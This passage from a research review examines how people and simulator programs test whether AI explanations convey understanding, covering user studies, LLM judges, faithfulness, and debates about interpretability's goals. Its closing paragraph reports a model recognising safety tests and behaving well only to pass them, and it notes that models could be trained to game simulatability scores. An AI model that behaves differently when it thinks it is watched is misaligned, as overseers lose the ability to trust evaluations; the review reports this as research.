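| After seeing how many answers were right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

On average, the online group answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly and the supervised group answered 2.85. Guessing would give an average of 1.86. By the end, 72 per cent of the online group and 63 per cent of the supervised group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations.

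The supervised group behaved much like Rozenblit and Keil's participants, since nearly half of them lowered their rating after writing their description. Only a quarter of the online group did, and their average rating hardly changed until they saw their results. They may not have tried hard enough for the writing to expose gaps in their understanding, as they spent under four minutes on the explanations, compared with nearly ten in the supervised group. The drop after they saw their results still shows that they had expected to do better, but a rating lowered after a bad mark mostly reflects the mark.

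The test was also demanding, since six of the questions asked for the model's prediction within a range of 20 percentage points. Chromik and colleagues had told participants that a rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, and someone could understand that and still pick the neighbouring range. The study also didn't test people before they saw the explanations. Their scores might have improved along with their ratings, which would justify the rise from 4.33 to 4.75. The online group had rated themselves above the middle of the scale even before seeing any explanation. The study therefore shows that people overrated their understanding of the model, but not how much of this the explanations caused.

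Other researchers have found signs of the same overconfidence. Warren and colleagues reported the illusion in 2023 with a system that predicts whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Experience with learned models doesn't seem to protect people from it. According to Chromik and colleagues, Harmanpreet Kaur and others observed in 2020 that data scientists and machine-learning engineers took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and didn't use them to find problems in the data or the model. Kaur's group thought the charts encouraged quick judgements instead of analysis. Dennis Collaris and others, who built explanations for fraud detection, noticed that their users did not question an explanation even when the researchers provoked them to.

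### What satisfaction questionnaires measure

Despite this evidence, researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people what they think of them. Many use Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale. People rate how far they agree with its seven statements, for example that they understand how the system works, that the explanation has enough detail and that it seems complete. Baer and colleagues note that the scale lacks psychometric validation, which is statistical evidence that a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to.

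In their 2026 study, Baer and colleagues used five of the statements, leaving out two that didn't suit their task. Participants who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others (correlations of 0.65 to 0.83), but their ratings were only weakly related to how well they predicted the AI. The statements clearly measure something in common, which could be how much people like the explanation. The correlations aren't evidence that the statements measure understanding, since answers to five questions about how attractive a chart looks would also be correlated.

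Hase and Bansal asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour, which is close to asking whether they understood that behaviour. These ratings did not seem to predict how much an explanation helped them answer counterfactual questions.

Satisfaction still matters for other reasons. If a bank's officers dislike its explanations, they will stop reading them. But an explanation can get a better rating because it hides something. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people saw either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones. Participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much with the misleading explanations. The loan surrogate could have this effect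 on an auditor because it contains nothing about long-term residents. She might think the model fairer than she would if she knew its full rule, and therefore rate the surrogate higher.

### Predicting the AI and deciding for oneself

Buçinca and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether ratings and prediction tests show which explanations help people make decisions. Both used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI judged three-quarters of the meals correctly. Its explanations showed four meals it had identified as similar in one half of the session and listed the ingredients it had recognised in the other.

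In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and then judged the meal for themselves. The table compares the two forms of explanation.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Preferred by people who predicted the AI | 62 per cent | 38 per cent |
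| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Preferred by people who judged the meals | 37 per cent | 63 per cent |

People who judged the meals preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals. The AI once mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the pictures of fries made the mistake easy to see. People who predicted the AI's answers preferred seeing similar meals.

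Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. People can't predict the AI without studying the explanation, and participants found the lists harder work, so they preferred the pictures. People judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. A follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend more closely to the explanations, and eight preferred the pictures.

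The experiments are strong evidence against choosing explanations by preference, especially as Buçinca and colleagues repeated both and got the same main results. They are weaker evidence against prediction tests, because people predicted the AI equally well with both forms of explanation, and their overall accuracy in judging the meals did not clearly differ either. The prediction test missed only the difference in how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. The explanations also differed slightly between the experiments, because those in the second stated what the AI recommended.

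In the judging experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendations with explanations were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw only the recommendations and 46 per cent for people who had no AI. The explanations helped, though people who had them still did no better than the AI would have done alone. The improvement doesn't show that they understood the AI, because someone who knows what churros look like can reject the AI's advice about them with no idea how it will judge the next meal.

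### Right answers for the wrong reasons

People can also do well on a prediction test without the understanding it is meant to detect. Baer and colleagues mention a distinction by Eoin Kenny and others between a person's mental models of the subject, of the AI and of how the explanations work. A good score can come from any of these. For instance, someone may learn which class goes with which highlighted shape and be unable to predict the class without the highlighting. Hase and Bansal's forward test avoids this because its test items have no explanations.

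Knowledge of the subject caused a problem in the meal experiment because the people who predicted the AI's answers also saw the true fat content of each meal. Participants averaged 64 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent if they had ignored the explanations and assumed that the AI was right. They scored only about 40 per cent on the meals for which the AI's explanation was wrong. Hase and Bansal's remedy of using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs would have removed the advantage of assuming that the AI was right. If a model makes too few errors for that, the experimenter can at least report the score on its errors separately, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

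A person may also rely on a cue that the model ignores but that usually accompanies one it uses. Suppose the loan application form includes the applicant's age, which the model doesn't use. Nine in ten long-term residents are over fifty, compared with one in ten other applicants, and age is unrelated to income or debt. An officer comes to believe that the model approves everyone over fifty, as well as anyone who meets the income and debt conditions. He will correctly predict the model's decision for 94 per cent of random applicants, the same share as someone who uses the surrogate. Yet he would wrongly tell an auditor that the bank discriminates by age, and would advise a 52-year-old with a low income and a new address to apply.

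To catch him, the experimenter needs applicants for whom age and time at an address lead to different predictions, such as a 35-year-old who has never left the family home. If these applicants also fail the income and debt conditions, he will get every one of them wrong. Some of Chromik and colleagues' participants seem to have done something similar. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, a pattern that uses only a few of the features. The test had no items chosen to expose such partial rules, so the scores can't show which rules people were following.

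A rule may also be right about ordinary cases but fail on rare ones, as the surrogate does with long-term residents. A random sample may contain few or no rare cases, so the experimenter has to add them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their three-bathroom apartment.

To guard against all of these shortcuts, the experimenter can list the simpler rules a participant might follow, such as "the model is always right", "older people get loans" and the surrogate, before the test. She runs each rule on many applications and picks test items on which its answer differs from the model's. This works only for shortcuts she has thought of. To find others, she can ask people in a pilot study to write down the model's rule, turn their answers into rules a computer can apply, and add items on which those rules fail.

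### Testing several abilities together

One reply to these problems is to use several tasks instead of relying on a single score. An evaluator can ask people to predict outputs, state the rule, find errors and suggest changes. Someone who has memorised answers may fail to put the rule in their own words, and someone who can only repeat the explanation may fail to apply it to a new case.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much this can help. Suppose 100 people understand the model and 100 do not. Of those who understand it, 90 pass a prediction test and 60 can state the rule. Of those who don't, 30 pass the prediction test by using a shortcut and 20 write an answer that the marker accepts.

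| What a person has to pass | People who understand | People who don't | Share of those passing who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 90 | 30 | 75 per cent |
| Stating the rule | 60 | 20 | 75 per cent |
| Both, if the results are unrelated within each group | 54 | 6 | 90 per cent |
| Both, if one shortcut works for both tests | 54 | 20 | 73 per cent |

A second test adds something only if the shortcut that works for the first doesn't also work for it. Few people can pass both tests without understanding when each requires a different shortcut. The officer who believes in the age rule could pass both tests without understanding if the prediction items were random and the marker only checked that he had mentioned income, debt and something about stable older people. An evaluator therefore learns most from tests with different weaknesses, and a second prediction test with similar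 items is a poor choice.

Requiring people to pass every test also excludes some who understand the model. In the last two rows, 46 of the 100 people who understand it fail at least one test. Baer and colleagues' results show the same problem. In the group of 51 people who saw 85 per cent correct highlighting, 17 named the right feature, but only eight of those 17 predicted at least 80 per cent of the test items. An evaluator who required both would count only those eight as having understood. Some of the other nine may have understood the rule but struggled to see it in a noisy curve, and others may have written the word "peaks" without understanding much.

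Researchers have combined several measures of understanding. Piltaver and colleagues (2014) asked people to check parts of decision trees, work out the trees' outputs and say which changes to an input would alter its classification. Hase and Bansal combined forward and counterfactual simulation with ratings, and Baer and colleagues combined prediction and ratings with a written rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people predicted a model's outputs and corrected its errors. Chromik and colleagues had people predict a model's outputs and write down how it works, but used the writing mainly to see whether it changed people's ratings.

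Different tests often give conflicting results. Hase and Bansal's Prototype method, for example, helped people with counterfactual questions but showed no benefit in forward simulation, so averaging the two scores would have misrepresented both results.

If understanding a model consists of several abilities, an explanation can improve one without changing another. Disagreement between tests is then less serious than it would be if they were all supposed to measure a single quantity. But a difference between two scores may also come from a flaw in one of the tests. An experimenter can check by giving both tests to people who already know the model's rule. If they predict the model's outputs well but describe the rule poorly, the writing test or its marking needs fixing.

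People in different roles need different abilities, so evaluators also have to decide in advance which score matters most. A high prediction score can't make up for an auditor's failure to find any faults, or a loan officer's failure to name a change that would get a refused applicant approved.

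## Can a language model take the person's place in the test?

Every explanation method in a user study needs its own group of participants. Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people to compare four versions of one explanation. Loan officers or doctors are harder to find than online volunteers. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) observe in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that most studies therefore compare only a few methods, which researchers often pick because they are well known.

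A program can take the same test thousands of times at little cost. Some researchers train a new model to do what the participants would do. Others use a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. They give it the explanations and have it predict the explained model's outputs. Researchers call a program in either role a simulator.

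### Training a program on what participants would see

Chen and colleagues named their method SimEvals. A researcher who wanted to compare attribution methods for the loan model would use it like this:

1. She collects many loan applications with their attributions, and pairs each with the correct answer to the test question, such as whether the model approves the applicant.
2. She trains a separate model, the agent, to produce these answers.
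3. She measures the agent's accuracy on new applications.
4. She repeats the procedure for each attribution method, and once without attributions.

If the agent does much better with one method than with the others, she tests that method on people.

Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. One was forward simulation with census records, and they took the human results for it from Hase and Bansal. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 people online, 20 per type of explanation. Each person practised on 15 items with feedback, then answered 15 more without it. In the furniture task, people saw an item's height, length and price, and said whether the pricing model would charge more if the item were longer. In the data task, they looked at charts of a model that predicts incomes and said whether its training data contained a fault. The fault was that the average age,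 38, had replaced the real ages of some high earners. The table shows some of the results, for agents that had plenty of data.

| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | LIME | 100 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Census records | Anchor | 94 per cent | 76 per cent |
| Census records | None | 89 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Furniture | LIME | 100 per cent | 69 per cent |
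| Furniture | Shapley values | 65 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Furniture | None | 60 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Fault in the data | Shapley values | 100 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Fault in the data | LIME | 76 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Fault in the data | None | 67 per cent | 41 per cent |

In each task, the explanation that helped the agent most also helped people most. But in the census task, the agent's results provide little independent support for LIME's lead over Anchor among people. Unlike Hase and Bansal's participants, the agent saw an explanation of every test item, and LIME's explanations included a probability that reveals the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave the agent only LIME's weights, its accuracy after 16 training examples fell from 94 to 86 per cent, below the 89 per cent it reached with Anchor. With 1,000 examples, LIME was slightly ahead again.

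The furniture task is better evidence, because people and agents saw the same kind of material. A positive Shapley value for length means that the item's length pushes its price above the average, not that a longer item would cost more, so these values didn't help agents or people much. LIME's scores did contain the answer, and the agent needed only four training examples to reach 93 per cent. Many of the 20 people who saw the scores also learned to use them, but others never did, so the human average was only 69 per cent.

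Pilot studies revealed other factors that affect people but not agents. Participants struggled when items had three or more features, so Chen and colleagues reduced the number to two. Participants also read instructions, which an agent never sees. When these described a positive score as contributing to a high price, several participants concluded that raising that feature's value would raise the price, and they kept to this strategy instead of learning from the feedback.

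An agent can do well with an explanation that would mislead people. Suppose a faulty program reverses the sign of every score in the loan attributions, so that a high income appears to count against the applicant. After enough training examples, an agent would do equally well with the reversed scores and the correct ones. A loan officer would take the reversed scores at face value and get most cases wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that SimEvals cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, and advise researchers to check faithfulness separately.

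A low score for the agent is more informative, since people are unlikely to find a pattern that a well-trained program can't find in the same material. But the researcher has to make sure the agent is capable. In the furniture task, an agent built from decision trees scored only 48 per cent with LIME after 16 examples, while the neural network scored about 95. After 64 examples, the trees were almost perfect too. A researcher who tried only the trees with 16 examples would have rejected LIME, the best explanation.

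### Students, teachers and single units

Danish Pruthi and others proposed a related measure in 2022. One model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The researchers train one student on the teacher's answers alone and another on its answers and explanations, then test how well each predicts the teacher's answers to new questions. The measure rates explanations by how much they improve the student's predictions. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the explanations accompany only the learning examples.

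In 2023, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI applied the idea of simulation to single units inside a language model. A second language model writes a short description of what makes a unit respond. A simulator uses only the description to predict how strongly the unit will respond to each piece of a text. The closer the predictions are to the unit's real responses, the higher the description's score.

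If one unit of the loan network responded only to applicants with ten or more years at one address, a simulator could test the description "responds to long residence". It would predict a strong response for someone with thirty years and a weak one for someone with two. The vague description might score as well as the exact one unless the test included applicants with nine or ten years. Even a perfect score would show only that the description predicts when the unit responds. An engineer would still have to find out how the unit affects the decision, for example by switching it off.

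### Do language models' explanations of themselves help?

A language model can also explain its own answers. It can write a post-hoc explanation after answering, or a chain of thought, which is a series of reasoning steps, before answering. Either can sound convincing without matching the computation that produced the answer.

Yanda Chen and others, in work published in 2024, tested such explanations by what they imply about other questions. Suppose a model answers "yes" to whether a whale can drown, and explains that all mammals need to breathe air. A reader can infer that it would also say "yes" about a dolphin, but the explanation doesn't help with a shark. The measure, which they call precision, covers only the follow-up questions that the explanation helps with:

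precision = correct predictions / follow-up questions on which the explanation allows a prediction

In tests, models did not consistently answer altered questions as their explanations implied. Precision alone doesn't show that an explanation was needed, since a reader might have predicted the answer about dolphins without one.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared predictions made with and without a model's explanations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 answered yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained their answers. Two other language models, one stronger than the other, served as simulators, which Hong and Roth call judges. Each simulator saw a question and the model's answer, with or without the explanation, and predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question.

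Hong and Roth suspected that the result would depend on how the follow-up questions were written, so they used seven kinds. Language models wrote three of these kinds. The other four came from controlled changes based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as replacing "all" with "some", substituting a related word or adding a relevant fact.

Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. Chains of thought were no better than post-hoc explanations. The judges also became less likely to repeat the model's original answer when predicting its next answer. For GPT-4, when the original answer was wrong and a language model had written the follow-up, the tendency to repeat it fell by 20 to 30 points.

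The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, gained far less. The table shows their results for some of the kinds of question.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Relevant fact added | 76 per cent | 82 per cent |
| "All" changed to "some", or similar | 82 per cent | 84 per cent |
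| All seven kinds | 61.4 per cent | 63.4 per cent |

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and judges, but this claim is too strong for people. Overall, people gave about 15 more correct answers out of 700 with explanations, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose much more clearly, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The experiments on the illusion of understanding also found that confidence rose much more than accuracy.

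The participants' comments suggest when an explanation helps. One participant read that subsidised school lunches go only to eligible pupils, and inferred how the model would answer a question about whether pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comparison as a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

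Some of the difference between judges and people may come from the scoring. Hong and Roth recorded how often the judges chose to guess, since they could decline, but people always had to guess. When the follow-up added a relevant fact, the weaker judge was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without an explanation, worse than a coin toss. Its gain with an explanation may partly reflect a greater readiness to answer. But the judges also matched people's individual predictions poorly. A judge gave the same yes-or-no answer as the person in about 60 per cent of cases, and two unrelated sets of coin tosses would agree in 50 per cent.

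### Reasoning that helps predict other models

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares models' own explanations with feature attributions, which a program turned into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Three models with seven or eight billion weights answered questions about short passages, or declined when the passage didn't contain the answer. The study had no human participants and used GPT-5-mini as the simulator. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5-mini saw the model's answer to one question and predicted the model's answer to the other.

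| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18 to 24 points |
| Most influential sentence | 10 to 17 points |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8 to 9 points |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3 to 4 points |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | 2 points |
| Most influential word | −1 to +1 point |

Chains of thought helped by far the most, although they had no advantage over post-hoc explanations in Hong and Roth's experiment with general-knowledge questions. Rewriting the attributions to read more smoothly removed most of their benefit, so fluency alone did not help the simulator. A second simulator, DeepSeek-R1, also gained most from chains of thought (18 points for one of the models).

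A chain of thought may help by revealing something about the passage rather than the model. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought already included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, but anyone who had read the passage carefully could have made the same prediction about any competent model.

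To measure this effect, the researchers gave the simulator one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points when the simulator predicted Llama and by an average of 18 when it predicted the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore remained when the reasoning came from a different model than the one being predicted. The other six points are better evidence that Llama's reasoning reveals something particular to Llama.

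This comparison matters to a wider dispute about whether such explanations are faithful. In a 2026 paper, Harry Mayne and others make what they call a positive case for faithfulness, because self-explanations help predict model behaviour. That argument works only if a model's own explanation helps more than an equally good explanation from another model. Otherwise, an explanation could count as faithful just because it correctly explains the right answer, even if the model reached that answer in a different way.

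The researchers also trained students using the method Pruthi and others proposed. Chains of thought were the only type of explanation that consistently improved the students. For attributions, the students' gains had little or no correlation with the simulator's, and sometimes a negative one. These correlations are very uncertain, since each compares only three models on two scores. An explanation that helps a simulator answer the current question may not help a student answer later ones.

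### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that a language model can score well on such tests while making little use of the explanations. They repeated and extended ConSim, a test that Poché and others had proposed a year earlier.

Poché and colleagues used four language models with at most 15 billion weights as simulators. The explained models were classifiers that sorted texts, such as film reviews by sentiment or short biographies by profession. The simulator always received a description of the task and the names of the classes. In most conditions it also received 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, and in some it received explanations too. The explanations were attributions from LIME, reasons written by another language model, or concepts (lists of words that stand for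 patterns inside the classifier). The simulator then predicted the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The researchers chose the texts so that half of the classifier's outputs were errors.

With three of the four simulators, concepts improved accuracy by only about one to three points. LIME's attributions produced a reliable gain with one simulator, and the written reasons produced none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse on average with every kind of explanation than without one.

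Small gains could mean that the explanations contained little new information, or that the simulators did not use it. Poché and colleagues looked for signs of the second. On several datasets, simulators that had only the task description and the class names still scored above 70 per cent. A simulator that always gave the *true* class would score 50, because the classifier was right half the time. If x is the share of the classifier's errors that the simulator reproduces, the most favourable case for a score of 70 is

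0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × x = 0.7, so x = 0.4

The simulator must therefore have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the errors with no information about the classifier. Presumably, some texts lead both models to the same error.

The film reviews provided the clearest evidence that the simulators were judging the sentiment of the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. Given only the class names, every simulator identified the true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time, but in every condition they agreed with the classifier on only about half the reviews. Across all the datasets, each simulator made the same prediction in any two conditions for 77 to 90 per cent of texts.

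The quality of the explanations made little difference. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against it. Average accuracy was 71.2 per cent with both methods. Explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even if its own answer differed, generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues think simulators mostly solve the task themselves when they can, though they don't claim to have proved that the explanations went unused. Their view fits the finding that explanations helped more when the classes were hard to distinguish, such as anger and annoyance.

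To guard against this shortcut, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1". The simulator then has to work out what the labels mean from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They invented an explanation that gives the original class name as the only concept, so that "Class 0" comes with the concept "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. But because it translates the labels back, it beat every real method, scoring 2 points more than the best of them and 14 more than no explanation.

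Hiding class names in the explanations would not solve the problem, since "operations" and "scalpel" point to surgeons almost as clearly. The classifier may also rely on these words, so a real explanation can both be informative and give the label away. The score doesn't separate these two effects.

Poché and colleagues recommend several precautions:

- Include more of the explained model's errors, because these distinguish it from the truth.
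- Add the useless explanation as a comparison whenever the class names are hidden.
- Use several capable simulators and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't already do.

The experiments used only fairly small language models that did not reason before answering, and tasks that had probably appeared in their training data. A larger model might follow explanations more closely, but it might also be better at solving the tasks without them.

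The loan model shows how the shortcut could distort a comparison. A language model has read a great deal about lending, and its idea of a sound loan might happen to match the income-and-debt conditions. It would then predict 94 per cent of random decisions correctly without any explanation, so the surrogate would add nothing to its score. A new loan officer, who knows much less about lending, could still learn a lot from the surrogate. To find out whether the language model uses an explanation of the full rule, the researcher should test it on low earners with ten years at one address, because the loan model approves them even though ordinary ideas about lending suggest a refusal.

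### What a simulator's score supports

If a simulator predicts a model much better with an explanation than without, and the researcher has ruled out leaks, the explanation contains information about the model that a program can extract. SimEvals can support this conclusion well because the agent has no prior knowledge and learns to read the explanations from examples. When the simulator is a language model, a lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the simulator may already have the information in the explanation or may solve the task without it.

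Explanations that help an agent may not help people. In the furniture and data tasks, large differences between agents corresponded to clear differences between groups of people, although people were much less accurate. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from small differences, and intend SimEvals only for choosing candidates for a human study. They give another example of agreement from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, in which people used a dog classifier's outputs, not its saliency maps, to decide whether its training labels were wrong. An agent given only the outputs was over 95 per cent accurate at this, and one given saliency maps was between 50 and 65 per cent accurate.

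In Hong and Roth's results, by contrast, language-model judges gained 15 to 31 points from explanations that barely helped people. A researcher who wants to replace people with a language model should therefore first test both on the same sample of items, under the same rules about guessing. The two should agree on which explanations help and by roughly how much. Similar average accuracy isn't enough, because the model and a person can both score 60 per cent while getting different cases wrong.

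*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses simulatability more cautiously, as one of several measures. Its automatic comparison of ways to highlight a text also measures faithfulness, complexity and agreement with human highlights. Highlighting pairs of related phrases, such as a person's name in a claim and in the evidence for it, did best on most measures. Highlighting single words did better on a faithfulness test that deletes the highlighted text.

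In another of Sun's experiments, simulatability is one of three measures of whether highlights reveal where a language model got its answer. The model reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training, for example about a country's capital. If it gives the passage's answer, it must have used the passage, and a good explanation should highlight the relevant words. She found that highly faithful methods were not necessarily good at this.

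Sun counts an explanation as useful only if it helps people achieve a goal. In a user study in her thesis, participants decided whether to accept a fact-checking AI's verdict on a claim, and could open two passages of evidence. Sixty-four per cent opened both passages for every claim. Some participants saw explanations of the verdict and others saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the explanations. A simulator that received only the explanations could not have revealed that people mainly wanted the evidence.

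Simulators' scores may become less reliable as researchers start to optimise for them. Sun reports that some researchers already train language models to give reasoning that makes their answers easier to simulate. A model could raise its score by describing its behaviour more accurately, but also by mentioning the answers to likely follow-up questions. Her own experiments give some reason for concern, since training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness often failed to improve its results on others.

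A simulator's score is weakest as evidence of whether a person understands the model. On Ylikoski's view, a simulator that could reliably answer what-if questions about the loan model might understand it, but that would not improve the loan officer's understanding. The simulator can also keep track of a thousand scores without tiring or forgetting any, which no loan officer can do.

Some explanations are intended for a program to read. If a bank uses a language model to monitor its loan model and report suspicious decisions, the bank needs to know how well the monitor performs with an explanation. The test should then use the same language model, since Llama-3.1-8B performed worse with explanations that slightly helped three other models.

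## Should interpretability methods aim at understanding or at practical results?

Few people want to understand a loan model for its own sake. Applicants want loans, regulators want fair treatment, and the bank wants its loans repaid. If there are easier ways to achieve these things, researchers who try to make models understandable may be pursuing the wrong goal.

### Krishnan's case against interpretability

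In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and related words are unclear, but her main objection is that researchers treat interpretability as an end rather than a means. She thinks they should start from the problems that opaque models cause and look for whatever solves them, which often won't involve explaining the model.

One such problem is whether anyone can be justified in relying on a model they don't understand. Krishnan answers that evidence of reliability can be enough. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Similarly, a bank could rely on its loan model if nearly all the borrowers the model approved had repaid.

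She treats discrimination similarly. An auditor who suspects that the loan model disadvantages recent immigrants can compare their approval rate with everyone else's without an explanation of the model. If the rates differ, the bank can retrain the model on different data or add a constraint that narrows the gap.

Krishnan's argument is less convincing when the auditor has to judge whether the gap is unfair. Part of the gap might come from lower incomes, which lenders are allowed to consider, and part from the ten-year condition, which no recent immigrant can meet. To separate the two, she has to know what the model would have decided if the immigrants had spent longer at their addresses. She can find out by submitting altered applications, so she may not need any XAI method. But the results give her some understanding of the model, and she needs that understanding to reach her verdict.

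### Explanations that help people act

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In a passage that Páez quotes, they want explanations to be "a means to help a data-subject act rather than merely understand". If a bank tells a refused applicant that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, she has something to aim for, and the bank can keep its model secret.

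Acting well can require more understanding than this suggests. Suppose the applicant finds a job that pays 40,000 and borrows 7,000 for a car to get there. Her debt is now 12,000, so the model rejects her again. She followed the explanation, but she didn't know that her debt would start to matter once her income rose. Páez thinks that understanding a system consists in using it successfully, and he counts fixing it, profiting from it and even gaming it as signs of understanding. On his view, Wachter and her co-authors are asking for a kind of understanding rather than an alternative to it.

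People can also act successfully on advice they don't understand. If an adviser tells the applicant to stay where she is and reapply in four years, she will get her loan without learning anything about the model, and the loan may be all she wants. But a researcher who judged explanations only by whether refused applicants later got loans would wait years for results, which would depend heavily on who happened to get a pay rise.

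### Unfamiliar inputs, responsibility and reasons

Evidence that a model is reliable comes from past cases, and new cases may differ from them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote starts from purposes, as Krishnan recommends, and argues that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens two of them. These are making sure that a model works beyond the cases it was developed on and helping clinicians make good decisions with machines.

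Krishnan could reply that the bank should retest its model whenever conditions change, for example if a housing shortage keeps people at their old addresses. That is sensible, but the bank has to realise that the change is relevant to the model. Understanding the model helps the bank decide which changes need a new test.

Methods that look inside a model don't always provide knowledge that holds up in new conditions. *Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a 2026 position paper, reports a pilot study of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B-IT. It compared predictions from a probe, which is a simple program trained to read some property from a network's internal activity, with predictions from the model's outward behaviour. The measure was the Brier score:

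Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Always predicting 50 per cent gives 0.25, and choosing between 0 and 100 per cent by coin toss gives 0.5 on average. On unfamiliar inputs, the probe scored 0.501 and the behavioural features 0.104.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also reports that probes fail when conditions change, and attributes this to training data that did not determine which internal features would carry over. These failures don't refute the argument from unfamiliar inputs, because having a probe that reads a number from a network is not the same as understanding the network. But they do show that anyone making the argument has to check that the understanding carries over.

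Responsibility is another reason to want understanding. The law can make the bank pay for harm regardless of what its staff understood, as it often does with makers of defective products, but this doesn't settle whether the officer who accepted a disastrous approval was careless. It would be unfair to blame him for not overruling the model if he couldn't have recognised the kind of case in which it goes wrong.

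The third reply is that people are owed reasons even if the model is perfectly reliable. A bank that tells a refused applicant only that its model is almost always right gives her nothing to dispute. If it tells her that the model counted six years at her address, she can point out that she has lived there for eleven. She can't use a reason she doesn't understand, so the bank has to make sure that she, or someone acting for her, understands it. This argument supports explaining individual decisions, but it gives researchers no reason to try to understand a whole network.

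### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often want to understand whole networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says that the field mainly seeks scientific understanding, for researchers and developers more than for users. But in December 2025 one of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind, announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a proxy task that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

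The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list, in the hope that each item stands for something a person would recognise. The team spent much of 2024 on this method, measuring progress by how few items the autoencoders needed and how closely the rewritten activity matched the original. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error would allow people to do. Colin and colleagues had similarly found that saliency maps with higher fidelity scores did not necessarily help people more.

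The team learned more when it tried to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' items would perform better on unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method, which worked despite a very incomplete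 understanding of the model.

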